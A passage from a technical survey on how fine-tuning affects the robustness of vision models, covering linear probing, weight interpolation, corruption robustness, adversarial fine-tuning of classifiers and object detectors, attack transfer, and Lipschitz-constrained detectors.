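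Kumar and colleagues tested the method on ten distribution shifts, in which the test images differ systematically from the training images. In one, they trained the model on sketches and tested it on classifying photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of object.

| Training method | Accuracy, same kind of images | Accuracy, shifted images | Trained on sketches, tested on other styles |
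|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 55.5% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Probe, then fine-tune | 85.7% | 68.9% | 80.7% |

The first two columns of scores are averages over all the datasets. Full fine-tuning is more accurate than linear probing on familiar images but less accurate on shifted ones. Even with the learning rate and stopping point chosen using the shifted test images, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

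On a dataset of 17 kinds of animal, full fine-tuning moved the features by 0.0188 on familiar images and 0.0167 on shifted ones. The theory predicts more movement on familiar images, but the difference was only about 13%. The starting head had a much clearer effect. Probe-then-fine-tune, which trains the head first, moved the features only about a twentieth as far.

Linear probing loses its advantage when the features are poor or the shift is slight. With an older backbone that was 10 points less accurate on ImageNet, full fine-tuning scored 71% on the shifted animal images and linear probing 66%. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set collected to resemble CIFAR-10 closely, full fine-tuning scored 92.3% and linear probing 82.7%.

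### Interpolating between the old and new weights

Another remedy lets fine-tuning do its damage and then goes part of the way back. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, took a weighted average of each weight before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ₁ for the fine-tuned weights, and α for a number between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning raised from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4. Averaging produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than either model alone. But the original model must already be able to do the task, because it has to supply matching weights to average with those of the fine-tuned head. CLIP can do this because the text features of the class names serve as a head.

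The largest CLIP model in the study scored 76.6% on ImageNet and averaged 73.4% on five shifted versions of it, including sketches, artworks and objects in unusual scenes. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raised the ImageNet score to 86.2% but lowered the shifted average to 68.6%. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models produced a model that scored 86.8% and 76.9%, higher than either of them on both measures.

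It is surprising that averaging the original and fine-tuned weights works, because averaging two networks trained from separate random starts usually gives one that does no better than guessing. But fine-tuning starts from the original weights, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high along the whole straight line between the two sets of weights. They left the reason open, but could say more about the case where only a linear head changes. Averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the class scores. The original model tends to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ordinary ones, so the averaged prediction tends to follow whichever model is more accurate on that kind of image.

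In the same experiments, two learning rates a factor of ten apart gave ImageNet scores within 0.3 points, but accuracy on shifted images differed by as much as 8 points. A developer who checks only ordinary accuracy would not notice the difference in robustness.

### How the two remedies held up

The two methods date from 2021 and 2022, and later tests have favoured interpolation. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on one of eight variants of ImageNet and measured the change in accuracy on the other seven. For a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, the average change was +0.7 points with linear probing, +1.3 with full fine-tuning, +2.3 with probe-then-fine-tune and +3.6 with interpolation. Full fine-tuning therefore did no harm on average here, and did slightly better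 than linear probing.

The serious losses occurred in CLIP backbones pretrained on the largest image-text datasets. One pretrained on two billion pairs had the highest average accuracy on the variants before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on small datasets, it did worse than models pretrained on far less data, and linear probing worked best for it. This partly fits the theory of Kumar and colleagues, in which fine-tuning can do more harm when the pretrained features are better. But the models that Hwang and colleagues pretrained with class labels had no such losses, and the theory does not explain why the kind of pretraining should matter.

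In *WiSE-OD*, Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025) applied the methods to object detection. They took a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO's colour photographs, adapted it to detect pedestrians in infrared images, and tested it under 14 corruptions at the highest severity.

| Training method | AP50, clean | Mean AP50, corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 93.7 | 56.4 |
| Heads only, backbone frozen | 91.8 | 71.0 |
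| Heads first, then everything | 92.2 | 70.0 |
| Halfway interpolation | 96.1 | 75.1 |

Full fine-tuning lowered the detector's score under corruption by nearly 15 points compared with a frozen backbone. Training the heads first prevented most of that loss, but the fine-tuning that followed brought almost no benefit. Interpolation had the best averages but failed badly on images with reduced contrast, where the interpolated detector scored 10.6, the fully fine-tuned one 0 and the original 47.5. Interpolating with a model that has failed completely may carry over much of the failure.

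Interpolation also needs a shared starting point. *Reparameterizing Your Object Detectors for Weight Space Programming* (2026) reports that simply averaging detectors with unrelated weights produces a model that misses the main objects in a picture, and proposes aligning their weights first. Probe-then-fine-tune has been used in federated learning, where many participants adapt a shared model to their own data. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) found it better than the alternatives at keeping what the shared model had learned.

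### Corruption robustness in detectors and segmenters

The evidence so far doesn't settle whether a backbone deliberately made robust stays robust downstream. Yamada and Otani compared four backbones pretrained on ImageNet. Three were ResNet-50s: a standard one, one trained with ANT, which adds noise that a second network learns to make as harmful as possible, and one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, which distort the training images in many ways. The fourth was Swin-T, a small vision transformer that computes attention within local windows and produces feature maps at several scales, as detectors need. It has 28 million weights, compared with the ResNet's 25 million, and was pretrained without any of these robustness methods.

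The researchers put a Mask R-CNN head on each backbone to detect objects in COCO, and a UperNet head to segment scenes in ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes. They first trained only the heads. The table gives the relative drop, in percent, for each group of corruptions, so lower is better.

| Frozen backbone | COCO: noise | Blur | Digital | Weather | ADE20K: noise | Blur | Digital | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
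| Standard ResNet-50 | 36.1 | 44.0 | 21.2 | 17.6 | 49.0 | 29.4 | 17.0 | 25.7 |
| ANT | 21.9 | 39.3 | 17.7 | 16.2 | 17.8 | 23.4 | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| DeepAugment+AugMix | 16.4 | 29.3 | 15.5 | 11.3 | 20.1 | 19.5 | 13.0 | 19.1 |
| Swin-T | 18.0 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 23.5 | 16.4 | 14.3 |

A frozen backbone passes its corruption robustness to the downstream model. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, performance on COCO drops by about 29% with the standard ResNet, 24% with ANT, 21% with Swin-T and 18% with DeepAugment+AugMix. On ADE20K, the drops for Swin-T and DeepAugment+AugMix are almost equal, at 17% and 18%. The corruptions a backbone helps against also depend on how it was trained. ANT, which trains on noise, helps greatly against noise but hardly at all against weather.

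Yamada and Otani then fine-tuned the whole model, including the backbone. The two robust ResNets still had smaller drops than the standard one on COCO and ADE20K, so fine-tuning had not erased all their robustness. But Swin-T now had the smallest drop on both tasks, whereas DeepAugment+AugMix had led on COCO when the backbone was frozen. They explain this by arguing that training on distorted images stores robustness in the weights, where fine-tuning can overwrite it, while robustness from the architecture remains when the weights change.

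The experiment supports this explanation but does not rule out others. It compares only two architectures, and Yamada and Otani fine-tuned each with its own customary settings, so some of Swin-T's advantage may come from the training recipe. *Robust Onion* (2026), a more recent study of detectors that take class names as text, also concludes that the vision backbone has the greatest influence on robustness to visual distortions.

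Larger Swin models also generally had smaller drops, but the 88-million-weight version did worse than the 50-million-weight one when both were pretrained only on the standard ImageNet. The 88-million-weight version did better after pretraining on the larger ImageNet-22k.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the standard ResNet had a smaller drop after full fine-tuning than ANT, DeepAugment+AugMix or Swin-T. Yamada and Otani suspect that robustness methods have become too closely fitted to ImageNet's own tests. CIFAR-10's images are also only 32 pixels wide, so noise or blur affects them differently from ImageNet photographs, which could also explain the result. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. In either case, a good score on corrupted ImageNet does not guarantee robustness on another task, even another classification task.

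### Slower fine-tuning and corrupted training images

If fine-tuning overwrites robust weights, a lower learning rate should overwrite them less. Yamada and Otani tested this with a ResNet-50 pretrained with PRIME, another method that distorts training images. They varied the learning rate and kept the computing budget fixed.

| Task | Highest rate | Middle rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (0.04, 0.02, 0.01) | 22.3% drop | 22.0% drop | 21.8% drop |
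| ADE20K (0.01, 0.005, 0.0025) | 29.7% drop | 30.8% drop | 26.1% drop |

They read this as partial confirmation, which is generous. On COCO, a fourfold reduction in the learning rate reduced the drop by only half a point, and on ADE20K the drop grew before it shrank. Clean scores fell at the lower rates on both tasks, and on COCO the scores on corrupted images fell too. These runs lowered the learning rate for the whole network, so they didn't test lowering it for the backbone alone, as Li and colleagues do in their detector.

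Developers can also apply the distortions during fine-tuning. When Yamada and Otani did this with the PRIME backbone on ADE20K, mIoU on corrupted images rose from 28.6 to 30.6 and the clean score hardly changed. On COCO, AP fell from 36.4 to 31.5 on clean images and from 28.3 to 24.8 on corrupted ones. The relative drop still improved, from 22.3% to 21.2%, but only because the clean score fell further than the corrupted one. PRIME was designed for classifiers, and the researchers had not tuned it for detection.

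Fine-tuning on images distorted with PRIME did not close the gap between the backbones either. The drop on COCO was 26.5% for the standard ResNet, 21.1% for DeepAugment+AugMix and 17.4% for Swin-T. On ADE20K, the drops were 28.2%, 25.4% and 16.9%, in the same order.

### Whether adversarial pretraining helps against corruption

Yamada and Otani also fine-tuned four adversarially pretrained ResNet-50s, with ℓ₂ budgets of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5, and concluded that adversarial pretraining does not help robustness transfer. They reached this conclusion because the model with the smallest budget had the best clean accuracy and the smallest drop under corruption on ImageNet, but the largest drop on COCO and ADE20K.

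The reversal shows that corruption robustness on ImageNet is a poor guide to corruption robustness downstream, but it does not support the broader conclusion. Adversarial pretraining with larger budgets made the downstream models more robust, as measured by relative drop, but lowered their clean scores.

Neither measure alone shows which model does best on the corrupted images, so the conclusion depends on the metric. The experiment also tested these detectors and segmenters only on corruptions such as noise and blur, not on adversarial attacks, so it does not show whether adversarial pretraining protects them against an attacker.

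### Why adversarial fine-tuning needs a robust start

Inherited robustness to deliberate attacks is much easier to lose. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) measured this loss in classifiers built on two vision transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. It compared full fine-tuning and linear probing with four methods that train the head and a small number of other weights, such as those in small added layers or the network's constant terms.

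Researchers fine-tuned robust backbones once on clean images and once on adversarial examples, then compared the results. After clean training, any robustness must come from pretraining. On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, adversarial fine-tuning accounted for 99% of the final robustness of the fully fine-tuned Swin, so clean full fine-tuning had preserved almost none of the backbone's robustness. With linear probing, adversarial training accounted for only 13%, and 87% was inherited. Among the models trained on clean images, the linearly probed one was at least 20 points more robust than any other, at similar accuracy.

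This is another example of feature distortion, under a harsher test. Linear probing cannot change the pretrained features, so it preserves the robust ones but cannot adapt them to a new task. On CIFAR-10, which the ImageNet features fit less well, probing had lower clean accuracy and no clear advantage in robustness. Hua and colleagues found a low-compute way to predict when adversarial probing will work well. Across 51 models on five datasets, the accuracy of clean probing relative to clean full fine-tuning correlated at 0.896 with the robustness of adversarial probing relative to adversarial full fine-tuning. If ordinary probing nearly matches ordinary fine-tuning on a task, adversarial probing is likely to do well there.

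Adversarial fine-tuning from a standard backbone gave far worse results. With attacks of 8/255 in training and testing, adversarial linear probing stayed below 5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Caltech256. No method that trains only some of the weights reached 20% on Caltech256. As in Xing and colleagues' tests, adversarially training the head could not make up for fragile features. Full fine-tuning did best from a standard backbone because it can rebuild the features, but it still fell well short of full fine-tuning from a robust backbone. CLIP's far larger pretraining set did not close this gap.

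*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports another drawback of adversarial fine-tuning. With standard Swin and ViT backbones on five datasets, adversarial fine-tuning at a fixed perturbation budget gave much lower clean accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning, and in some cases training failed altogether. The task mattered more than the backbone. The paper proposes varying the budget during training.

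### Robust Linear Initialization

Even with a robust backbone, a random head sends large gradients into the features at the start of adversarial fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues adapted probe-then-fine-tune to this setting and called the result Robust Linear Initialization:

1. Take an adversarially pretrained backbone and freeze it.
2. Train a linear head on adversarial examples, computing each attack through the whole model.
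3. Unfreeze the backbone and continue adversarial training on all the weights, starting from that head.

The next table shows their results with a Swin backbone. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack at 8/255.

| Dataset | Full fine-tuning, random head | Linear probing only | Robust Linear Initialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0 / 59.1 | 84.2 / 37.3 | 94.2 / 60.9 |
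| CIFAR-100 | 74.4 / 35.6 | 67.7 / 25.5 | 76.3 / 37.4 |
| Caltech256 | 77.4 / 49.1 | 81.8 / 54.5 | 83.8 / 55.4 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 70.8 / 31.6 | 69.9 / 24.6 | 74.3 / 32.0 |
| Stanford Dogs | 65.9 / 24.8 | 91.6 / 45.5 | 91.6 / 45.6 |
| Average | 76.3 / 40.0 | 79.0 / 37.5 | 84.0 / 46.3 |

The method improved both scores on every dataset, but Stanford Dogs accounts for much of the average gain. Without it, the average gain in robustness falls from 6.2 points to 2.6. The dataset's photographs come from ImageNet, so the backbone already had features for these breeds, and the final stage of training added almost nothing beyond probing.

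The benefit is also smaller for methods that train fewer weights. Robust Linear Initialization added an average of 3.9 points of clean accuracy and 2.4 points of robustness across the four fine-tuning methods tested with it, but it made three of the four less robust on the bird images.

Part of the improvement comes simply from having a trained head. On Caltech256, robustness was 49.1% with a random head, 52.9% with a head trained on clean images and 55.4% with one trained on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the head trained on clean images barely helped, raising robustness from 59.1% to 59.3%, while the adversarially trained head raised it to 60.9%.

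Hua and colleagues repeated the tests with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone. On Stanford Dogs, adversarial linear probing kept 73.5% accuracy at 4/255, more than any other method with a random head. At 8/255 it kept 30.9%, and all of those methods except full fine-tuning did better. The researchers suggest this is because the backbone was pretrained with a budget of 4/255. If a model inherits most of its robustness, it may have little protection against attacks that exceed the pretraining budget.

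### Single-step attacks at a quarter of the time

Robust Linear Initialization requires adversarial training twice, which is slow. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, timed 40 passes through Caltech256 with a Swin transformer on one GPU. Clean full fine-tuning took 2.3 hours, and adversarial full fine-tuning with 7-step PGD took 13.5 hours. Adversarial linear probing still took 12 hours, although it updates only the head. Nearly all the time goes into computing the attacks, so freezing the backbone saves little.

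The fast gradient sign method needs only one step per attack, but it is known for causing catastrophic overfitting when used to train from scratch. The network learns to withstand the single-step attack but suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to PGD. In one of Zhao and Bagchi's runs, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with the method at 8/255 ended with almost no robustness to PGD.

Starting from a robust backbone prevented this at the usual perturbation budgets. At 4/255, Swin models trained with single-step attacks had PGD accuracy 0.39 points lower than models trained with 7-step PGD, averaged over five datasets and four fine-tuning methods. At 8/255, the gap was 1.39 points. The single-step models had slightly higher clean accuracy and took about a quarter of the time to train. On the two datasets also tested with AutoAttack, the average gaps were half a point or less. The PGD figures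 are the best each model reached on the test set during training, so they are somewhat optimistic for both single-step and 7-step training.

Full fine-tuning with single-step attacks began to overfit at 12/255, and at 16/255 it produced models 10 points less robust than those trained with PGD. Linear probing did not overfit even at 32/255. Zhao and Bagchi think that restricting how far the features can change keeps the network from reaching the solutions that cause this overfitting. All these models started from robust backbones, so the finding does not extend to standard ones.

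On Stanford Dogs at 8/255, using single-step attacks for both stages of Robust Linear Initialization reduced training time from 749 minutes to 182 and robustness from 36.6% to 35.3%. Using the single-step attack for probing and PGD for full fine-tuning took 466 minutes and gave the highest robustness of the four combinations, 37.4%.

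## Object detectors under attack

For classifiers, adversarial fine-tuning works far better from a robust backbone than from a standard one. It is less obvious that this should hold for detectors, because an attacker can target how they locate objects as well as how they classify them, and because their neck and heads start from random weights rather than robust pretrained ones.

### What an attacker can target

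For an image with K labelled objects, a detector's loss is

L = Σ l_cls(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ l_reg(b̂ᵢ, bᵢ)

where yᵢ and bᵢ are the true class and box of object i, ŷᵢ and b̂ᵢ are the detector's outputs, and both sums run over the K objects. Li and colleagues run PGD on three versions of this loss.

- The classification attack raises only the first sum. The pedestrian's box may stay where it was while the score for "person" collapses.
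- The box attack raises only the second sum. For the pedestrian in the street photograph, pushing the box 27 pixels sideways is enough for AP50 to count the detection as an error.
- The combined attack raises both sums and weights each object according to how many objects of its class the image contains. Otherwise a dozen parked cars could dominate the loss and leave the one pedestrian almost untouched.

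Each of the three attacks reduces an ordinary detector's accuracy to almost zero. On COCO, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, a standard Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone falls from 62.2 AP50 to 0.1 under either the classification or the box attack, and to 0.0 under the combined attack. The box attack does much less damage than the other two to adversarially trained detectors. Li and colleagues sorted the errors by type and found that the classification attack mostly makes detectors miss objects or report objects in empty background, while confusion between classes accounts for less of the damage.

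### Earlier defences under a stronger attack

Earlier defences trained the detector adversarially on the detection data but started from a standard backbone. MTD generates its training examples by increasing either the classification or the localization loss, whichever is larger for each object. CWAT uses a combined loss weighted by class. AARD, also known as RobustDet, adds a small network that classifies each image as adversarial or clean and adjusts the detector's processing accordingly.

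Earlier tests of these methods used single-step attacks, or PGD with a step size equal to the whole budget. Steps that large limit PGD to a few values per pixel. With a budget of 8 and a step of 8, a pixel that starts at 120 can only become 112, 120 or 128. Li and colleagues tried four step sizes, found that a quarter of the budget did the most damage, and retested the defences with it. The table gives AP50 on PASCAL VOC, an older dataset with 20 classes, under attacks with a budget of 8/255. The detector is SSD, an early one-stage model that predicts boxes directly from several feature maps.

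| Training | Clean | Classification attack | Box attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| AARD | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 |
| Plain adversarial training | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| CWAT with a robust backbone | 57.4 | 27.7 | 44.9 | 26.1 |

AARD's developers reported a score of 41.5 under the classification attack. Li and colleagues used the released code and weights, kept the same budget and changed only the step size, and the score dropped to 0.7, below that of the undefended detector. AARD's added network recognised large perturbations but not those built up in several small steps. MTD and CWAT do provide protection, but no more than adversarial training on the plain detection loss. The old figures still circulate, and *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial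 Attacks* (2026) ranks RobustDet above MTD and CWAT on both clean and attacked images.

Changing the backbone and the training settings (last row of the table) improves results more than any of the specialised losses did. The gain is larger with Faster R-CNN, where these changes raise the score of plain adversarial training from 19.0 to 32.2 under the classification attack and from 58.5 to 69.7 on clean images.

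### The recipe and its ablation

Li and colleagues start from the ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues trained adversarially on ImageNet. They then train the whole detector adversarially with the AdamW optimiser, setting the backbone's learning rate to a tenth of the usual value.

"Free" adversarial training saves time by using each gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbation. The detector sees each batch four times in a row so that the perturbation can build up. Ordinary adversarial training with ten PGD steps needs eleven gradient computations for every weight update. Under the classification attack, the detector scored 32.4 with ordinary adversarial training and 32.2 with the "free" version. Adversarial pretraining of the backbone takes three or four times as long as standard pretraining, but developers can download the pretrained backbone.

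The ablation varied the starting backbone, its learning rate and the optimiser. The scores are AP50 for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, and "attacked" means under the classification attack at 8/255.

| Starting backbone | Backbone learning rate | SGD, clean | SGD, attacked | AdamW, clean | AdamW, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, from ImageNet | Full | 44.6 | 15.7 | 48.4 | 18.3 |
| Standard, from a trained detector | Full | 58.5 | 19.0 | 54.2 | 20.0 |
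| Robust | Full | 64.7 | 29.0 | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Robust | One tenth | 67.9 | 31.1 | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| Robust | Frozen | 61.9 | 28.8 | 64.5 | 30.0 |

The frozen row is the most informative about inheritance because adversarial training changes only the neck and heads. The detector still scores 30.0, ten points more than the best detector that started from a standard backbone and had all its weights trained adversarially. Letting the backbone adapt slowly adds about two points under attack and five on clean images.

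Training the backbone at the full learning rate can erase nearly all the benefit of starting with a robust one. Under AdamW, the robust backbone scores 21.2, barely above the 20.0 of a standard one, even though the training is adversarial throughout. Under SGD, it loses only about two points at the full rate. This is probably because SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, whereas AdamW divides each step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so weights with tiny gradients move almost as far as the rest. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. The full rate is also 0.01 for SGD but 0.0001 for AdamW, so the two columns do not show the same amount of change.

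With AdamW, backbone learning rates from a hundredth to a tenth of the usual rate gave scores between 30.8 and 32.2, but a fifth of the usual rate lowered the score to 28.5. Doubling the length of training lowered the score under attack from 32.2 to 31.2. Much longer adversarial training could not make up for a standard backbone, since robustness levelled off well below what the recipe achieves.

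### Results on COCO

Li and colleagues then applied the recipe to the two-stage Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR, three detectors with very different heads. FCOS predicts a box directly from each position of the feature maps. DN-DETR uses a transformer that outputs a set of objects and does not need to remove duplicates. Each cell gives AP50 on clean images, then under the classification attack at 4/255.

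| Detector | Standard training | Adversarial, standard ResNet-50 | Adversarial, robust ResNet-50 | Adversarial, robust ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 | 55.4 / 32.4 |
| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 | 53.8 / 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

ConvNeXt-T is a newer convolutional network with larger filters and about as many weights as ResNet-50.

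A robust backbone makes these detectors more robust. It also makes adversarially trained detectors more accurate on clean images, though still less accurate than detectors that never had adversarial training. On clean images, Faster R-CNN with the robust ResNet-50 scores 8 points higher than the competing adversarially trained detector and 13 points lower than the standard detector. The protection is also uneven. On small objects, all three detectors with the robust ResNet-50 score only 5 to 6 points on COCO's stricter AP under the classification attack. Against the box attack, the robust backbone raised DN-DETR's AP50 only from 43.6 to 43.8.

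The recipe requires published robust weights for the detector's backbone. *PBCAT* (2025), which extends the recipe to attacks with printed patches, notes that the popular YOLO detectors use custom backbones for which no such weights exist.

### Inheritance without adversarial fine-tuning

The recipe adversarially fine-tunes every detector, so these results show the value of starting from a robust backbone, but not how much robustness a detector would inherit from its backbone if the detector itself were trained only on clean images.

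In *FROD*, Awais, Lyu and colleagues (2023) tested this on PASCAL VOC with RetinaNet, another one-stage detector. They used a robust backbone, retrained three of its four blocks on clean images and ran a 10-step PGD attack on the classification loss. The detector scored 0.4 AP50 under attack, compared with 0.01 with a standard backbone, so clean fine-tuning had erased practically all the robustness.

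Two changes recovered much of the lost robustness. The first was to retrain at most one block of the backbone. The second was to let batch normalisation adjust to the detection images. Batch normalisation layers rescale features using running averages of their mean and spread, which detector code usually freezes at their ImageNet values. Unfreezing these averages raised the score under attack from 10.2 to 20.3, with a clean score of 67.1. In the same comparison, CWAT scored 22.4 under attack and 51.3 on clean images, after training that took more than 13 times as long. A mostly frozen robust backbone therefore gave nearly as much robustness as full adversarial training from a standard backbone, with far less loss of clean accuracy. Adding a short phase of single-step adversarial training at the end raised the score under attack to 25.2 and lowered the clean score by about two points.

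### Does the backbone matter more than the head?

Li and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more for adversarial robustness than the detection-specific modules. Part of their evidence is that three dissimilar detectors with the robust ResNet-50 backbone have similar scores under the classification attack, between 25.2 and 27.7. Changing the backbone to ConvNeXt-T raises all three scores by 4 to 7 points.

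The backbone's effect looks closer to the head's under the other attacks. Against the combined attack, Faster R-CNN with the robust ResNet-50 scores 29.3 and FCOS 24.0, a gap of 5.3 points between heads. Switching to ConvNeXt-T adds 6.6 points for Faster R-CNN, 6.4 for FCOS and 3.5 for DN-DETR. If each detector is judged by the most damaging of the three attacks, the heads are 3.4 points apart and switching backbones adds between 3.5 and 6.9 points, so the backbone still has the larger effect, though only barely for DN-DETR.

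A cleaner test keeps the architecture fixed and changes only the pretraining. Li and colleagues had two sets of robust weights for ConvNeXt-T, from research groups that used different adversarial training methods. The next table lists each backbone's ImageNet accuracy under AutoAttack and the AP50 under the classification attack for the detectors built on it.

| Backbone weights | ImageNet under attack | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | DN-DETR |
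|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.4% | 25.5 | 25.2 | 27.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T, weaker pretraining | 44.4% | 29.8 | 29.5 | 28.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T, stronger pretraining | 48.8% | 32.4 | 31.7 | 32.0 |

Better pretraining of the same network adds 2 to 3 points to every detector, which is good evidence that detectors inherit robustness from the backbone's weights as well as its architecture. For Faster R-CNN and FCOS, each extra point of robust accuracy on ImageNet is associated with roughly half a point of AP50 under attack, regardless of the backbone's architecture. DN-DETR doesn't follow that pattern, since it gains little from the first step and a lot from the second.

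The experiments cover only three sets of weights from two architectures, both small convolutional networks with under 30 million weights, which is thin evidence for a general rule. *Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey, lists robust ImageNet models as large as a vision transformer with a billion weights, which keeps 71.0% accuracy under attack. The experiments don't show whether a detector would keep gaining half a point for each point its backbone gains at that level.

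Li and colleagues acted on their conclusion by moving computation from the heads to the backbone. They added three blocks to ConvNeXt-T, adversarially pretrained it again, and made the heads narrower or shallower. Under the classification attack, Faster R-CNN's score rose from 32.4 to 33.3, FCOS's from 31.7 to 33.3 and DN-DETR's from 32.0 to 32.8, and all three ran slightly faster. But clean scores also rose by about a point, so the gains may reflect better detection overall rather than greater robustness. They also didn't test the opposite arrangement, a smaller backbone with a larger head.

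Their explanation is that each layer can amplify a perturbation, so suppressing it early helps. To test this, they split an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classifier into two halves with about equal numbers of weights and adversarially trained one half at a time. Accuracy under PGD at 4/255 was 38.6% when they trained the early half and 9.9% when they trained the late half. This fits the explanation, but both halves belong to the backbone, so the result is evidence about depth and only indirect evidence about detector heads.

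### Evidence from ordinary backbones

Larger comparisons of detectors without adversarial training have given mixed results. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) attacked many of the 61 detectors in its benchmark with PGD and a close variant of it. Detectors with transformer backbones were only marginally more robust than those with convolutional backbones. The detector TOOD was relatively robust with a Swin-B backbone but among the least robust with ConvNeXt-B, which supports the view that the backbone can determine how robust a detector is when the head is fixed. This result also suggests that ConvNeXt-T did well in Li and colleagues' detectors because of its adversarial pretraining, and that the ConvNeXt design offers little protection by itself.

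Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared eight ResNet-50s, one pretrained with labels and seven without. None was adversarially pretrained. Under attack on ImageNet, the most robust model, MoCoV3, lost 46% of its accuracy, and the model pretrained with labels lost 55%. When the models were used as frozen backbones in a Faster R-CNN that detects people, attacks lowered the scores of both by 79%, and the scores of all eight by between 75% and 85%. The researchers suggest that the task-specific parts of a detector may override the robustness of its backbone.

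The two findings can be reconciled. The differences in robustness among these eight backbones are small compared with the difference adversarial training makes, and the attacks on the detectors differed in kind from those on the classifiers. If a modest advantage on ImageNet disappears in a detector, that doesn't imply a large one would. But Çağatan and colleagues' result is the relevant one for a developer choosing among ordinary backbones, and it gives little reason to expect that a somewhat more robust classifier will produce a more robust detector.

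### Attacks that carry over to other detectors

If the vulnerability lies mainly in the backbone, an attack computed on one detector should work better on another detector with the same backbone than on one with the same head. Li and colleagues tested this with their adversarially trained models. Faster R-CNN with ConvNeXt-T scored 55.4 on clean COCO images. Attacks computed on FCOS with the same backbone reduced its score to 36.3, while attacks computed on three ResNet-50 detectors, including a Faster R-CNN, reduced it only to between 41.0 and 42.6. The difference was much smaller for DN-DETR with ResNet-50, which scored 34 under attacks from detectors that shared its backbone and 35 to 36 under attacks from detectors that did not.

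Ordinary detectors show the reverse pattern. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) measured transfer as the AP that the target loses divided by the AP that the source loses on the same adversarial images. They computed PGD attacks on DETR, the transformer detector from which DN-DETR descends, with a ResNet-50 backbone. On COCO, the transfer rate was 106% to DETR with the deeper ResNet-101, which means the target lost slightly more AP than the source. The rate was 55% to Faster R-CNN, which also had a ResNet-50. The attack therefore transferred better to a detector with a different backbone than to one with a different head. On KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, the rates were 96% and 78%, respectively.

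Differences in the set-ups may explain the conflict. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are versions of one design and are much more similar to each other than to ConvNeXt-T. Nazeri and colleagues' detectors had also been trained normally, so the shared ImageNet weights had no robust features to preserve, and fine-tuning could make them diverge. In 2017, *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* had already found that perturbations transfer mainly between networks with the same structure. How well an attack transfers seems to depend on how much the two detectors differ overall, not only in their backbones. Developers should therefore not rely on changing only the head or only the backbone to protect a detector from attacks computed on public models.

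### Limiting how fast the output can change

All the robustness so far comes from training on adversarial examples. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, build it into the layers of an SSD instead. A network g has Lipschitz constant C if, for every image x and every change δ,

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ C × ‖δ‖

with both lengths measured in the ℓ₂ sense. The left side is the feature displacement that limits the damage to a linear head. Adversarial pretraining keeps it small near images like those in the pretraining data, whereas a Lipschitz constant caps it for every possible image.

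The constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. Ten layers that can each double a perturbation could enlarge it 1,024 times, while ten layers with a constant of 1 cannot enlarge it at all. A convolution's constant is its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it stretches any input. Capping that value would be enough for the bound, but the smaller singular values would then shrink the training signal from layer to layer. So Lébé and colleagues push all of them towards 1 by repeating

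M ← (3/2) M − (1/2) M Mᵀ M

on the matrix M of filter weights. Each singular value s becomes 1.5s − 0.5s³, so 0.8 becomes 0.944 and then 0.995. They also replace the activation functions and most of the pooling with versions that have a constant of 1. The head that predicts boxes stays unconstrained, because it is unclear how well constrained networks can predict coordinates.

A looser variant, SLipSSD, rescales the layers' outputs, which allows a larger constant but improves accuracy on clean images. The table gives AP50 without adversarial training. KITTI images are resized to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and LARD consists of simulated views of runways from landing aircraft. The vanishing attack is designed to stop the detector from reporting any objects.

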